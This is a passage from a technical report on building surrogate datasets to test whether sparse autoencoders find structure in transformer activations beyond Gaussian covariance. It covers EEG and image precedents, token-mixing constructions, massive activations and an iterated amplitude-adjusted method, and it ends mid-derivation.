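The same choice affects a study of brain recordings. In *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani (2026) predicted each electrode's signal from a weighted sum of the other electrodes' signals at the same instant. They used scalp recordings (EEG) from 15 people and recordings from inside the skull in 12 patients. They measured accuracy by the distance correlation between the real and predicted signals, which in theory is zero only if the two are independent. They then trained and tested the same model on three kinds of surrogate data.

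| Data | Scalp EEG | Intracranial |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.553 |
| Phases shuffled | 0.124 | 0.181 |
| Phases shuffled, distribution of values kept | 0.184 | 0.232 |
| Blocks of time shuffled | 0.160 | 0.201 |

Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani conclude that the model relies on structured temporal and cross-channel organization. They are right about the cross-channel organization, but the surrogates do not support the temporal claim. Their algorithm processes each channel separately, so it also destroys the correlations between electrodes. A weighted sum of the other electrodes then cannot predict an electrode's signal, whether or not timing matters. The small distance correlations that remain need not indicate dependence, because the standard sample version of the measure is never negative and is usually above zero for short independent records.

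The main model doesn't use temporal order. Shuffling the time points in the same way for every electrode would not change its average training error for any given weights. Adding signals from up to 60 milliseconds earlier barely improved the results, from 0.908 to 0.910 for EEG. Phase randomization with shared angles would have been more informative. It keeps the covariance between electrodes, and the ordinary least-squares version of this regression depends only on that covariance, so it should fit those surrogates just as well. The study did not test this mathematical prediction.

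*Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (Albers, Marriott and Tatsuno, 2025) uses a statistic that measures higher-order structure directly. The data are 17-electrode recordings from 32 people. In each trial, participants looked at a cross, saw an instruction, and then imagined standing up, imagined sitting down, or did nothing in particular. Each task had 45 trials.

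They first converted each signal to ones and zeros, with a one wherever its power was unusually high. For any three electrodes there are eight possible patterns, such as 101. From their probabilities one can compute

$$\theta_{123} = \log\left(p_{111}\,p_{100}\,p_{010}\,p_{001}\right) - \log\left(p_{000}\,p_{011}\,p_{101}\,p_{110}\right),$$

which is zero when single electrodes and pairs account for all the structure. The final statistic measures how much information this third-order part carries about whether the person was imagining the movement. With so few trials, the usual theoretical null distribution fitted badly, so they used surrogates with the same power spectrum and distribution of values as the recordings.

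The period when participants looked at the cross also served as a negative control, because they did not yet know which task would follow and the two conditions should not have differed. At a threshold of 1%, about 7 of the 680 possible triplets should be significant by chance. The median share of significant triplets was closer to 1% in this period and higher during the instruction and the task. However, the amount of information was small, and simulations showed that much of a third-order dependence disappears when oscillating signals replace idealised binary ones.

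This is better evidence of higher-order interactions than the regression study provides. However, Albers and colleagues say that their surrogates keep the spectrum and the values, but do not mention correlations between electrodes. If the surrogates lost these, pairwise correlations could explain part of the result. Turning correlated Gaussian signals into ones and zeros at a high threshold generally makes $\theta_{123}$ nonzero, so a change in pairwise correlation when the task begins could look like a third-order effect. The period with the cross would not reveal this problem, because pairwise correlations should be the same in both conditions during that period.

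### Edge filters from natural images

For interpretability, the most relevant precedent is from vision. Neurons called simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and orientation. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that a method with no knowledge of neurons could learn similar features from photographs of nature. They described each patch of 16 by 16 pixels as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns and minimised

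$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $I$ is the patch, the $\phi_i$ are the patterns and the $a_i$ are their weights. The penalty $S$, for example the absolute value, favours solutions in which most weights are near zero. Most of the learned patterns were localised, oriented edges.

Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters in 1997 by applying ICA to patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They compared them with two other sets of filters that also make their outputs uncorrelated. Principal component analysis gave waves that extend across the whole patch, and a symmetric form of whitening gave small spots with no orientation. Whitening does not determine the rotation of the filters, and the three sets differ by little more than a rotation, so the covariance gives no reason to prefer the edges to the waves or the spots. The ICA filters had more heavy-tailed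 outputs on natural images than the other two sets.

Olshausen and Field also ran their method on artificial images, and two of these tests amount to a surrogate control. The independent sparse sources were single pixels in one test and gratings (regular stripes across the whole patch) in the other. The method recovered the pixels from the first dataset and the gratings from the second. If all the sources have equal variance and the gratings form a complete orthonormal set, both datasets have the same covariance, proportional to the identity matrix, and the learned patterns differ only because of the higher-order structure.

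#### What remains after phase scrambling

Phase scrambling is phase randomization in two dimensions. It keeps an image's power at each spatial frequency and orientation but turns its objects into a cloudy texture. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, so random phases remove it. A filter's response to the scrambled image is a sum of many waves with independent phases, so it is close to Gaussian unless a few waves dominate.

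After whitening, a Gaussian cloud looks the same in every direction, so ICA should not favour edges over any other rotation. The same applies to sparse coding with an absolute-value penalty and orthogonal patterns. Take the two-source cloud from the first section, where each source was zero 90% of the time. The average absolute weight is 0.32 with patterns along the axes and 0.42 with patterns along the diagonals, so the penalty favours the axes. For the Gaussian surrogate, the average is 0.80 in every direction.

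This derivation covers only the choice between rotations. Olshausen and Field's patterns did not have to be orthogonal, and without that constraint the covariance can still influence what sparse coding learns. An algorithm will also return some set of filters even when the data do not favour any.

In practice, scrambled photographs can depart from the ideal in two ways. The first is the two-dimensional version of mismatched ends. A photograph's left and right borders rarely match, nor do its top and bottom, and these mismatches add power along the horizontal and vertical directions. Scrambling spreads this power over the image as faint stripes. A method trained on these images could learn horizontal and vertical filters that reflect the photograph's borders.

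The second arises when an analyst scrambles many photographs separately and pools them. Suppose half of the scrambled images have a variance of 1.6 and half have 0.4. Each image is Gaussian noise, but the pool has variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 1.08, because the high-contrast images supply most of the large values. If the images differ only in contrast, all directions are equally non-Gaussian after whitening, so ICA still cannot single any out. If they also differ in how their power is distributed over frequencies, some directions become less Gaussian than others. For patches that wrap around at the edges, the least Gaussian directions are waves across the whole patch. ICA could therefore find reproducible filters in the scrambled images, but they would look like gratings rather than local edges.

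So a good control for the claim that natural images have edge-like components should examine the shape of the filters as well as their kurtosis, because differences in contrast alone could produce heavy tails. Finding localised edge filters at many orientations for natural images, but not for scrambled ones, would be much stronger evidence that the alignment of phases matters.

### Matching the surrogate to the claim

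A surrogate should keep every property that the simpler explanation relies on and remove the structure that the claim is about. If it removes more, rejecting the null hypothesis is hard to interpret, as when the surrogate removed the electrodes' correlations along with their timing. If it keeps part of the phenomenon, as autoregressive surrogates keep real dynamics, failing to reject the null hypothesis does not mean that the phenomenon is absent.

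The same mistakes are easy to make with a language model's activations. Shuffling each coordinate separately across tokens keeps each coordinate's distribution of values but destroys the covariance between coordinates. An SAE would probably reconstruct the real activations better than these surrogates simply because correlated coordinates are easier to compress. A surrogate has to keep the whole covariance matrix to test whether the SAE benefits from anything beyond those correlations.

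## How is a Gaussian surrogate made from a model's activations?

Phase randomization needs ordered data for its Fourier transform, but the coordinates of an activation vector have no meaningful order. Coordinate 17 is no closer to coordinate 18 than to coordinate 500. Renumbering the coordinates and changing the model's weights to match would not change the function the model computes.

A Fourier transform across coordinates would also lose the covariance. If every token gets its own random angles, the covariance between two coordinates becomes the average over all pairs equally far apart in the numbering, counting the last coordinate as next to the first. Suppose three coordinates have variances 4, 1 and 1, and only the first two correlate, with a covariance of 1.5. In the surrogate, every coordinate would have variance 2 on average and every pair a covariance of 0.5.

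Tokens have an order, so the transform can run along the token axis instead. But we don't need an order if we only want a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance.

### Drawing new vectors

The simplest construction draws a vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal values and computes

$$x' = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z.$$

This reverses whitening. The covariance of $x'$ is $\Sigma^{1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[zz^{\mathsf T}]\,\Sigma^{1/2} = \Sigma$, because $\mathbb{E}[zz^{\mathsf T}]$ is the identity.

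Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, estimated the mean and covariance of 32,000 activations from GPT-2 small, an early language model whose activations have 768 coordinates. They then drew vectors from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did the same for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, whose tokens are image patches.

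These are fitted surrogates in the sense of the first section, so their sample covariance varies around the estimate.

### Mixing the tokens

The second construction keeps the sample covariance exactly. Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of activations after subtracting the mean from every row. Choose a random $n \times n$ matrix $Q$ that is orthogonal, meaning $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$, and that leaves a column of ones unchanged. Then set $X' = QX$. Each surrogate row is a weighted sum of all the real rows, and

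$$X'^{\mathsf T}X' = X^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Q X = X^{\mathsf T}X.$$

If $Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, then $Q^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ too, so the columns of $X'$ still sum to zero, and adding $\mu$ back to every row gives the surrogate the same mean as the original activations.

One can draw an orthogonal matrix uniformly at random by multiplying random reflections, each acting on one dimension fewer than the last. *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes this algorithm, which Diaconis and Shahshahani published in 1987. The analyst preserves the mean by applying the algorithm only within the $n-1$ dimensions perpendicular to the column of ones.

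For a million tokens, $Q$ would have $10^{12}$ entries and take up four terabytes in single precision. Fortunately, there is no need to build it. Draw an $n \times d$ matrix $Z$ of standard normal values, with $n > d$, subtract its column means, and compute

$$X' = Z\,(Z^{\mathsf T}Z)^{-1/2}\,(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{1/2}.$$

The first two factors give $d$ random perpendicular columns of unit length. Multiplying by a uniformly random $Q$ would give columns with the same distribution, so this method makes the same surrogate with much less computation. It is the many-dimensional version of the exact Gaussian surrogates in the first section.

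The mixing has to be across tokens. Random orthogonal matrix simulation, described in *Targetting Kollo Skewness with Random Orthogonal Matrix Simulation* (2020), also matches a mean and covariance exactly, but it applies its random rotation to the coordinates. Rotating whitened activations this way only turns the cloud of points, so the sparse cloud from the first section would still have many points piled at its centre.

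#### Why the mixed rows are nearly Gaussian

Each coordinate of the activations is a column of $n$ numbers. Its surrogate values are the dot products of that column with the rows of $Q$, each of which is close to a random unit vector. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* explains why such a product is nearly normal. A random unit vector is a vector of independent normal values divided by its length. Before the division, the dot product is exactly normal, and it stays nearly normal afterward because the length barely varies in high dimensions.

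This argument assumes nothing about the real values. Suppose a coordinate is 100 on one token out of 10,000 and zero on the rest, so its variance is about 1. Mixing turns the single spike into normal variation with a standard deviation of about 1 across all 10,000 tokens. The excess kurtosis of a surrogate value over random draws of $Q$ is $-6/(n+1)$ for any original column.

The surrogate rows are not quite independent, since their sample covariance is fixed. The entries of $Q$ have to satisfy similar constraints, because its rows have unit length and are perpendicular to each other. *Distances between Random Orthogonal Matrices and Independent Normals* (2017) uses these constraints to calculate averages of products of entries.

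$Q$ must mix many rows to destroy the higher-order structure. Shuffling the tokens also multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix that preserves the mean, but it only reorders the rows, so all the higher-order structure within rows remains.

### Phase randomization as a special case

A circulant matrix is one in which each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, wrapping round at the end. Let $F$ be the discrete Fourier transform, scaled so that $F^{*}F = I$, where the star means conjugate transpose. In matrix form, phase randomization with shared angles is

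$$X' = F^{*}DF\,X, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}(e^{i\varphi_0}, \dots, e^{i\varphi_{n-1}}).$$

So $Q = F^{*}DF$, which is circulant because it is diagonal in the Fourier basis. The conjugate symmetry of the angles makes $Q$ real, and $Q$ is orthogonal because every diagonal entry of $D$ has absolute value one. Since $\varphi_0 = 0$, $Q$ leaves the column of ones unchanged.

The four-point example from the section on phase randomization shows this in numbers. There, an angle of 53.13° turned $(6, -1, -4, -1)$ into $(4, -5, -2, 3)$. The matrix that does it is

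$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 & 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row sums to 1, its squares also sum to 1, and any two rows are perpendicular.

The matrix form also shows why phase randomization keeps the correlations between neighbouring tokens. If $S$ is the matrix that shifts every token by one place, a circulant $Q$ satisfies $QS = SQ$, so $X'^{\mathsf T}SX' = X^{\mathsf T}SX$. A general $Q$ does not commute with $S$, so it destroys these correlations. It also has $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ free parameters, compared with about $n/2$ angles for phase randomization.

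### Which tokens share a covariance?

Both constructions treat all tokens as draws from one Gaussian. This is a strong assumption, because activations depend on a token's position, document and identity. If a fraction $p_g$ of tokens belongs to group $g$, with mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, the overall covariance is

$$\Sigma = \sum_g p_g \Sigma_g + \sum_g p_g(\mu_g - \mu)(\mu_g - \mu)^{\mathsf T}.$$

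A pooled surrogate keeps the total covariance but not the division of tokens into groups. Suppose that 1% of tokens are commas, that the difference between commas and other tokens accounts for 20% of the variance along some direction, and that each group is Gaussian with the same variance. The pooled data then have an excess kurtosis of 3.8 along that direction. A test against the pooled surrogate would reject the null only because commas differ from other tokens.

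To rule this out, the analyst can draw each token from its own group's Gaussian, or mix rows only within groups. The null hypothesis is then that activations are Gaussian within each group. But a surrogate that keeps a separate mean for every word in the vocabulary also keeps any latent that is active on just one word. If a researcher counts such latents as features, using this surrogate removes them from the test.

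Small groups cause a further problem. A word that occurs once has a mean equal to its only activation, so the surrogate copies the data. If a group has no more than $d+1$ tokens (and no exact linear redundancy among them), whitening it within its own span always gives equally spaced points, meaning every pair is the same distance apart, whether or not the data came from a Gaussian. A 512-token document in a model with 768 coordinates is therefore too short to be tested on its own in this way. A practical compromise is to give each group its own mean but use one within-group covariance for all groups.

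#### Position and neighbouring tokens

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how activations change along a text in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled each activation $x$ to unit length and estimated the effective number of directions in use at position $t$ as $1/\mathrm{tr}(C_t^2)$, where $C_t$ is the average of $xx^{\mathsf T}$ at that position over many texts. This number equals $k$ if the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in the original texts but stayed nearly constant in a surrogate made by shuffling the tokens within each text.

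The shuffled surrogate tests whether the statistics depend on position. It cannot test whether activations are Gaussian, because shuffling leaves every vector intact. But the result is evidence against using a single covariance for all positions, because $C_t$ is a second-order statistic.

Neighbouring tokens are also correlated. Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the preceding 500 activations. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, so they plotted a baseline for comparison. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so even if the variance were spread evenly over all directions, a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain 22% of it, and probably more when a few directions dominate.

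A standard SAE processes each token separately and its training objective is a sum over tokens, so the order of the rows doesn't change the objective. Correlation between tokens still affects the test, because correlated tokens contain less information than the same number of independent ones. For a Gaussian coordinate whose correlation with its value $k$ tokens earlier is $0.8^k$, the estimated excess kurtosis in a long sample has about 2.4 times the variance it would have if the tokens were independent. A nominal 5% test that uses surrogates with independent rows would then reject a true Gaussian null about 20% of the time.

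One solution is to phase-randomize along the token axis, but this assumes stationarity, which the measurements of Lubana and colleagues contradict. Another is to keep only a few widely spaced tokens from each document, so that the rows are closer to independent.

#### The first token

In many language models, the first token of a text has massive activations, values many times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much these activations affect the covariance. The table gives the percentage of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Special tokens are markers that the tokenizer adds, such as one for the start of the text.

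| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.24 | 91.25 | 91.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52 | 66.73 | 14.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65 | 91.60 | 91.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87 | 99.68 | 99.68 |

If the GPT-2 covariance includes the first position, the surrogate matches the total variance of the real activations but distributes it differently across tokens. In the real data, the first tokens account for nearly all the variance along the first component, and the other tokens vary far less along it. The surrogate spreads this variance across all tokens. Its variance along the first component is 29 times the variance in all other directions combined, so a typical surrogate token deviates 5.4 times as far along that component as in all other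 directions combined. Training an SAE on that surrogate would be a very different problem for reasons unrelated to features.

Excluding the first position solves this for GPT-2 and for Llama with its start marker, but the dominant direction remains in Qwen and Pythia. Those models need either a surrogate that keeps the heavy tails, which the next section covers, or a more thorough exclusion of outlying tokens.

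### How many tokens does the estimate need?

The estimated covariance of $n$ tokens has at most $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so $n$ must at least exceed $d$. In practice it should be much larger. For independent Gaussian tokens, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory implies that the ratio of estimated to true variance, over all possible directions, runs from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. Applied to the sample sizes in three studies, it gives these ranges:

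| Estimate | Tokens | Coordinates | Estimated / true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giglemiani and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 768 | 0.71 to 1.33 |
| Delisle and Tan, Qwen-2.5-7B | 200,000 | 3,584 | 0.75 to 1.29 |
| Li, SigLIP | 784,000 | 768 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

Keeping the error below 10% in every direction takes about 420 tokens per coordinate, which is 320,000 tokens for GPT-2 small and 1.7 million for a model with 4,096 coordinates. Real tokens are correlated and heavy-tailed, so these numbers are underestimates.

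The errors also systematically spread the eigenvalues apart, and drawing fresh samples from the estimate spreads them again. This makes the surrogates slightly easier to compress than data from the true Gaussian. Exact matching avoids the second spread because it gives the surrogates the same sample covariance as the real data.

#### Small eigenvalues and shrinkage

Small eigenvalues don't cause problems when drawing surrogates, because computing $\Sigma^{1/2}$ involves no division, but they do when a method whitens the data, because whitening divides by their square roots. Delisle and Tan stabilised their whitening by adding $10^{-4}$ times the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component has 99.87% of the variance, so the added amount is about 275 times the average of the other eigenvalues. A direction with that average eigenvalue would have a variance of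 about 0.004 after whitening, instead of 1, so the method shrinks the first component but hardly whitens the data.

Shrinkage, a standard remedy for noisy covariance estimates, has the same problem. It replaces the estimate with

$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I,$$

which pulls all eigenvalues towards their average. For Qwen, that average consists almost entirely of the first component, and an $\alpha$ of only 1% would make the variance in a typical other direction almost nine times too large. The surrogate would no longer match the second-order statistics, which was its whole purpose. With plenty of tokens it is better not to shrink at all. For small groups, shrinking each covariance towards the pooled one makes more sense than shrinking it towards the identity.

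Double precision is a sensible default for calculating covariances. The average small eigenvalue in Qwen is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ of the largest, only a few times the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Delisle and Tan used double precision for the covariances in their comparison of layers in Pythia-160M.

### The same preprocessing for both

SAE training code usually centres and rescales activations first. The surrogates must go through the same steps, because the rank test requires the discriminating statistic to be calculated the same way for every dataset, and preprocessing is part of that calculation. Li drew mean-zero Gaussian tokens with the covariance of the scaled real tokens, then centred and scaled them by their own statistics. Li also used the same recipe to train SAEs on the surrogates as on the real activations.

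Subtracting the same mean from every vector and dividing by the same number keeps a Gaussian dataset Gaussian, but normalising each token separately does not. For example, layer normalisation gives every vector the length $\sqrt{d}$, before any learned rescaling. If the real activations have been layer-normalised and the surrogates haven't, any statistic sensitive to length will separate them, and the test will reject the null hypothesis because of the normalisation alone.

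Passing the surrogates through the normalisation removes that difference but can create another. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the final normalisation reduced the first component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%. If a mean-zero Gaussian has 64% of its variance along one direction and the rest spread over many, scaling every vector to the same length reduces that share only to about 44%. The analyst therefore has to recheck the covariance where the activations enter the SAE, and may need to adjust the Gaussian until the normalised surrogates match the normalised data.

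Steps that discard tokens should come before fitting the covariance. In one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. This discarded 0.8% of tokens and lowered the first principal component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. A Gaussian fitted before filtering would have almost no vectors above ten times its own median norm, so the same filter would barely change it. Nearly all its variance would still lie along one direction, which accounts for little of the variance in the filtered real data.

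## How can a surrogate keep the heavy tails of transformer activations?

In a million draws from a Gaussian with 768 coordinates, only one or two of the 768 million values will lie more than six standard deviations from their mean. Transformer activations contain many more values this extreme, and some are far larger. Any statistic that is sensitive to large values will therefore separate real activations from Gaussian surrogates, whatever other structure the activations have. A test for subtler structure needs surrogates with heavy tails too.

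### Massive activations

The most extreme values are massive activations, which occur at a few coordinates on a few tokens. According to earlier work that Delisle and Tan summarise, these values can be mostly independent of the text, early feed-forward layers produce them, and later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that have them.

Training produces the heavy tails of transformer activations. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component accounts for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 21% after layer 1 and 93% after layer 3. In copies of the model with random weights, it accounts for about 4% to 5% in every layer.

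The model also relies on them. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coefficient along this component with the average, Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, but it hardly rose when they used the average for the same token position instead. GPT-2 therefore relies mainly on how the component varies with position.

About 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens have an unusually large norm. If the coefficient along the first component took one value on those tokens and another on the rest, its excess kurtosis would be 66 and the larger value would be 8.4 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds that about twice in $10^{17}$ draws.

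### The effect on SAE evaluation

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten language models, with several random seeds for each. These were TopK SAEs, which keep at most the 64 largest latents on each token and set the others to zero. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

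Here $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, and "content" means everything outside that component. The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so when $w_1$ is close to one, the total error is tiny even if the content error is large.

They also measured seed stability. A latent counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another run. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then calculated the percentage of the top 50 that were shared.

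| Model | Variance along first component | Total FVU | Content FVU | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

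In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents most important to the model had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would instead expect the most important latents to be the easiest to find again.

Many different sets of latents can rebuild a single direction. Let $v$ be the first component and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The decoder directions $0.5v + 0.87u$ and $0.5v - 0.87u$ add up to $v$, so two latents with these directions rebuild $av$ exactly if both have activation $a$. Any other $u$ would work too, and each seed can end up with a different one. Removing one of the two latents leaves an error of $0.87a$ along $u$, because the $u$ terms no longer cancel. Each latent therefore looks very important even though $u$ was arbitrary.

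A single latent along $v$ would need a total activation of $a$, while the pair needs $2a$. TopK training does not penalize the larger total, but a penalty on the size of activations does. With this penalty, 94.9% of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 SAEs were shared, compared with 6.4% without it. Sparsity and reconstruction error barely changed.

The main correction, called bypass, subtracts each activation's projection on the first component before it enters the SAE and adds it back to the output. The last column of the table shows the effect on seed stability. Bypass also reduced the content error, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. For an already trained SAE, excluding latents partly aligned with the first component from the ranking instead gave similar stability.

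The correction changes which latents come first, but not how stable the whole dictionary is. Only 44% to 68% of all latents were shared, with or without the correction. Auto-interpretability scores for the most important latents rose in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models that Delisle and Tan tested, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

#### Consequences for surrogate tests

A Gaussian surrogate has the same $w_1$ as the real activations, so total FVU distinguishes the two poorly, and the comparison should use content FVU instead. If an SAE left 33% of Qwen's content variance unexplained on real activations and 50% on surrogates, total FVU would rise only from 0.04% to 0.06%. An error of 0.1% along the first component would change total FVU by more than that.

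In Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 latents active on large-norm tokens had directions partly aligned with the first component, compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens. A Gaussian surrogate spreads that component's variance over all tokens, so an SAE trained on the surrogate might use most of its active latents for such directions on every token and reconstruct the content badly. This is a prediction, since Delisle and Tan did not train SAEs on surrogates.

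Low seed stability among such latents isn't evidence of higher-order structure either, because the two-latent construction works for any distribution of $a$, including a Gaussian one.

An analyst could avoid all this by discarding the massive tokens, but the result would then apply only to ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without large-norm tokens. These SAEs were slightly better than standard ones on the remaining tokens, but their total FVU on all tokens was 3.5, worse than always predicting the mean.

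### Amplitude adjustment for signals

Measured signals pose a similar problem because their values are rarely Gaussian. The usual null hypothesis in signal analysis is that a linear Gaussian process produced the signal and a fixed, monotone distortion, perhaps in the measuring instrument, then changed its values. *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* describes this hypothesis as the closest that linear dynamics can come to nonlinearity.

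The amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT) makes surrogates for this null in three steps:

1. Draw as many Gaussian values as there are data points, and arrange them in the same rank order as the data, with the largest where the data are largest and so on.
2. Phase-randomize this Gaussian series.
3. Arrange the original data values in the rank order of the phase-randomized series.

The result contains exactly the original values in a new order. Its power spectrum is only approximately the same as the original's, although *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) states that the two are the same. If the null hypothesis holds, the first step undoes the distortion and the last step restores it, so the surrogate reproduces the correlations of a long series but matches those of a short one less closely. Nagarajan mentions reports that the surrogate's spectrum is too flat, which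 means that the surrogate is less correlated over time than the data.

Schreiber and Schmitz showed in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* (1996) that this bias can make a linear signal look nonlinear. They proposed an iterated version, IAAFT, which starts from a shuffled copy of the data or an AAFT surrogate and alternates two steps. The first step replaces the Fourier amplitudes with those of the data and keeps the current phases, which makes the spectrum exact but leaves the values approximate. The second step restores the data's values by rank, after which the values are exact and the spectrum is approximate. The software package in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* returns both the version with the exact spectrum and the one with the exact values, and prints the discrepancy between them. In their 1997 comparison of test statistics, Schreiber and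 Schmitz wrote that plain AAFT is accurate enough if the distortion or the correlations are not too strong.

#### When the constraints leave nothing to randomize

Restoring the values and amplitudes in turn can fail by reproducing the original series, as it does for the four-point series from the section on phase randomization. There, randomizing the phases turned $(6, -1, -4, -1)$ into $(4, -5, -2, 3)$. Putting the original values in that rank order gives $(6, -4, -1, -1)$, whose products two steps apart sum to −4, compared with −46 for the original. Restoring the amplitudes gives about $(5.6, -3.0, -3.6, 1.0)$. Restoring the values by rank then gives $(6, -1, -4, -1)$ again.

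This was bound to happen if the iteration converged, because of the 12 possible arrangements of the four values, only the original and its three rotations have the right spectrum. A long series has far more arrangements, but each added constraint still makes the surrogates more like the data.

#### Structure that the iteration puts back

Räth and Monetti (2008) found a subtler version of this problem in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*. AAFT and IAAFT randomize the phases only once, before the first inverse transform. Räth and Monetti plotted each phase against the next to check whether the phases were still random in the finished surrogate.

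They generated a linear series, $x_{n+1} = 0.7x_n + \xi_n$ with Gaussian noise $\xi_n$, and replaced two of its points with large spikes. A spike at time $t$ has phase $-2\pi kt/N$ at frequency $k$, so its phases lie on a straight line and each one determines the next. Phases were strongly coupled in both the series with spikes and its IAAFT surrogate, which has to contain the same two values. Some of the coupling remained after they removed the spikes from the surrogate, so the iteration itself had introduced it. An activation matrix with a few massive values is similar to the series with spikes.

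Spikes are not the only cause of this coupling, since Räth and Monetti also found it in surrogates of the chaotic Lorenz system, even after first giving the data Gaussian values. They then compared these surrogates with "controlled phase" surrogates, in which they imposed random phases at every iteration. The data's nonlinear prediction error differed from the surrogate average by 33% for IAAFT, 51% for AAFT and 70% for controlled phases, and all three differences were significant. In a variant that let the spectrum vary between surrogates, the difference was 5.9 standard deviations for controlled phases but only 2.1 for IAAFT, which they did not count as significant. The structure left in IAAFT surrogates can therefore hide a real effect.

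However, their method gives surrogates with Gaussian values, so it removes the heavy tails from both sides of the comparison. For activations, this would mean replacing the real values in each coordinate with Gaussian values of the same rank, then comparing the result with a plain Gaussian surrogate. This is a valid test of dependence between coordinates, but transforming each coordinate separately turns straight directions into curves. An SAE trained on the transformed activations would therefore not be the one researchers want to test.

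### Carrying the idea over to vectors

For activation vectors, the covariance matrix takes the place of the power spectrum. Let $X$ be the centred activations, with covariance $\Sigma$.

1. Make a Gaussian surrogate $Y$ with covariance $\Sigma$, as in the previous section.
2. In each column of $Y$, replace the largest value with the largest real value of that coordinate, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.
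3. Compute the covariance $C$ of the result and replace $Y$ with $YT$, where
$$T = C^{-1/2}\left(C^{1/2}\,\Sigma\, C^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} C^{-1/2}.$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing, then add the mean back.

$T$ is symmetric and $TCT = \Sigma$, so the third step restores the covariance exactly. Of the matrices that do this, $T$ moves the rows least. Stopping after step 2 gives the exact values in every coordinate but an approximate covariance, while stopping after step 3 gives the reverse. For signals, Schreiber and Schmitz write that the better choice depends on the data and the measure. For an SAE or another covariance-sensitive method, it makes sense to stop after step 3, although in post-ReLU activations some values that should be zero will be slightly negative.

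This adaptation of IAAFT is derived in this report and has no record on transformers. Giglemiani et al. and Li drew plain Gaussian vectors instead. Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani ran five rounds of ordinary IAAFT on each electrode separately, with no step to restore the correlations between electrodes. The evidence that the iteration converges comes from signals, so anyone who uses the vector version should report how far the approximately matched property is from its target.

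### How large is the bias?

The first pass through step 2 generally weakens correlations. Lognormal variables, which are exponentials of Gaussian ones, show by how much. If two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ have correlation $\rho$, their exponentials have correlation

$$r = \frac{e^{\rho\sigma^2}-1}{e^{\sigma^2}-1}.$$

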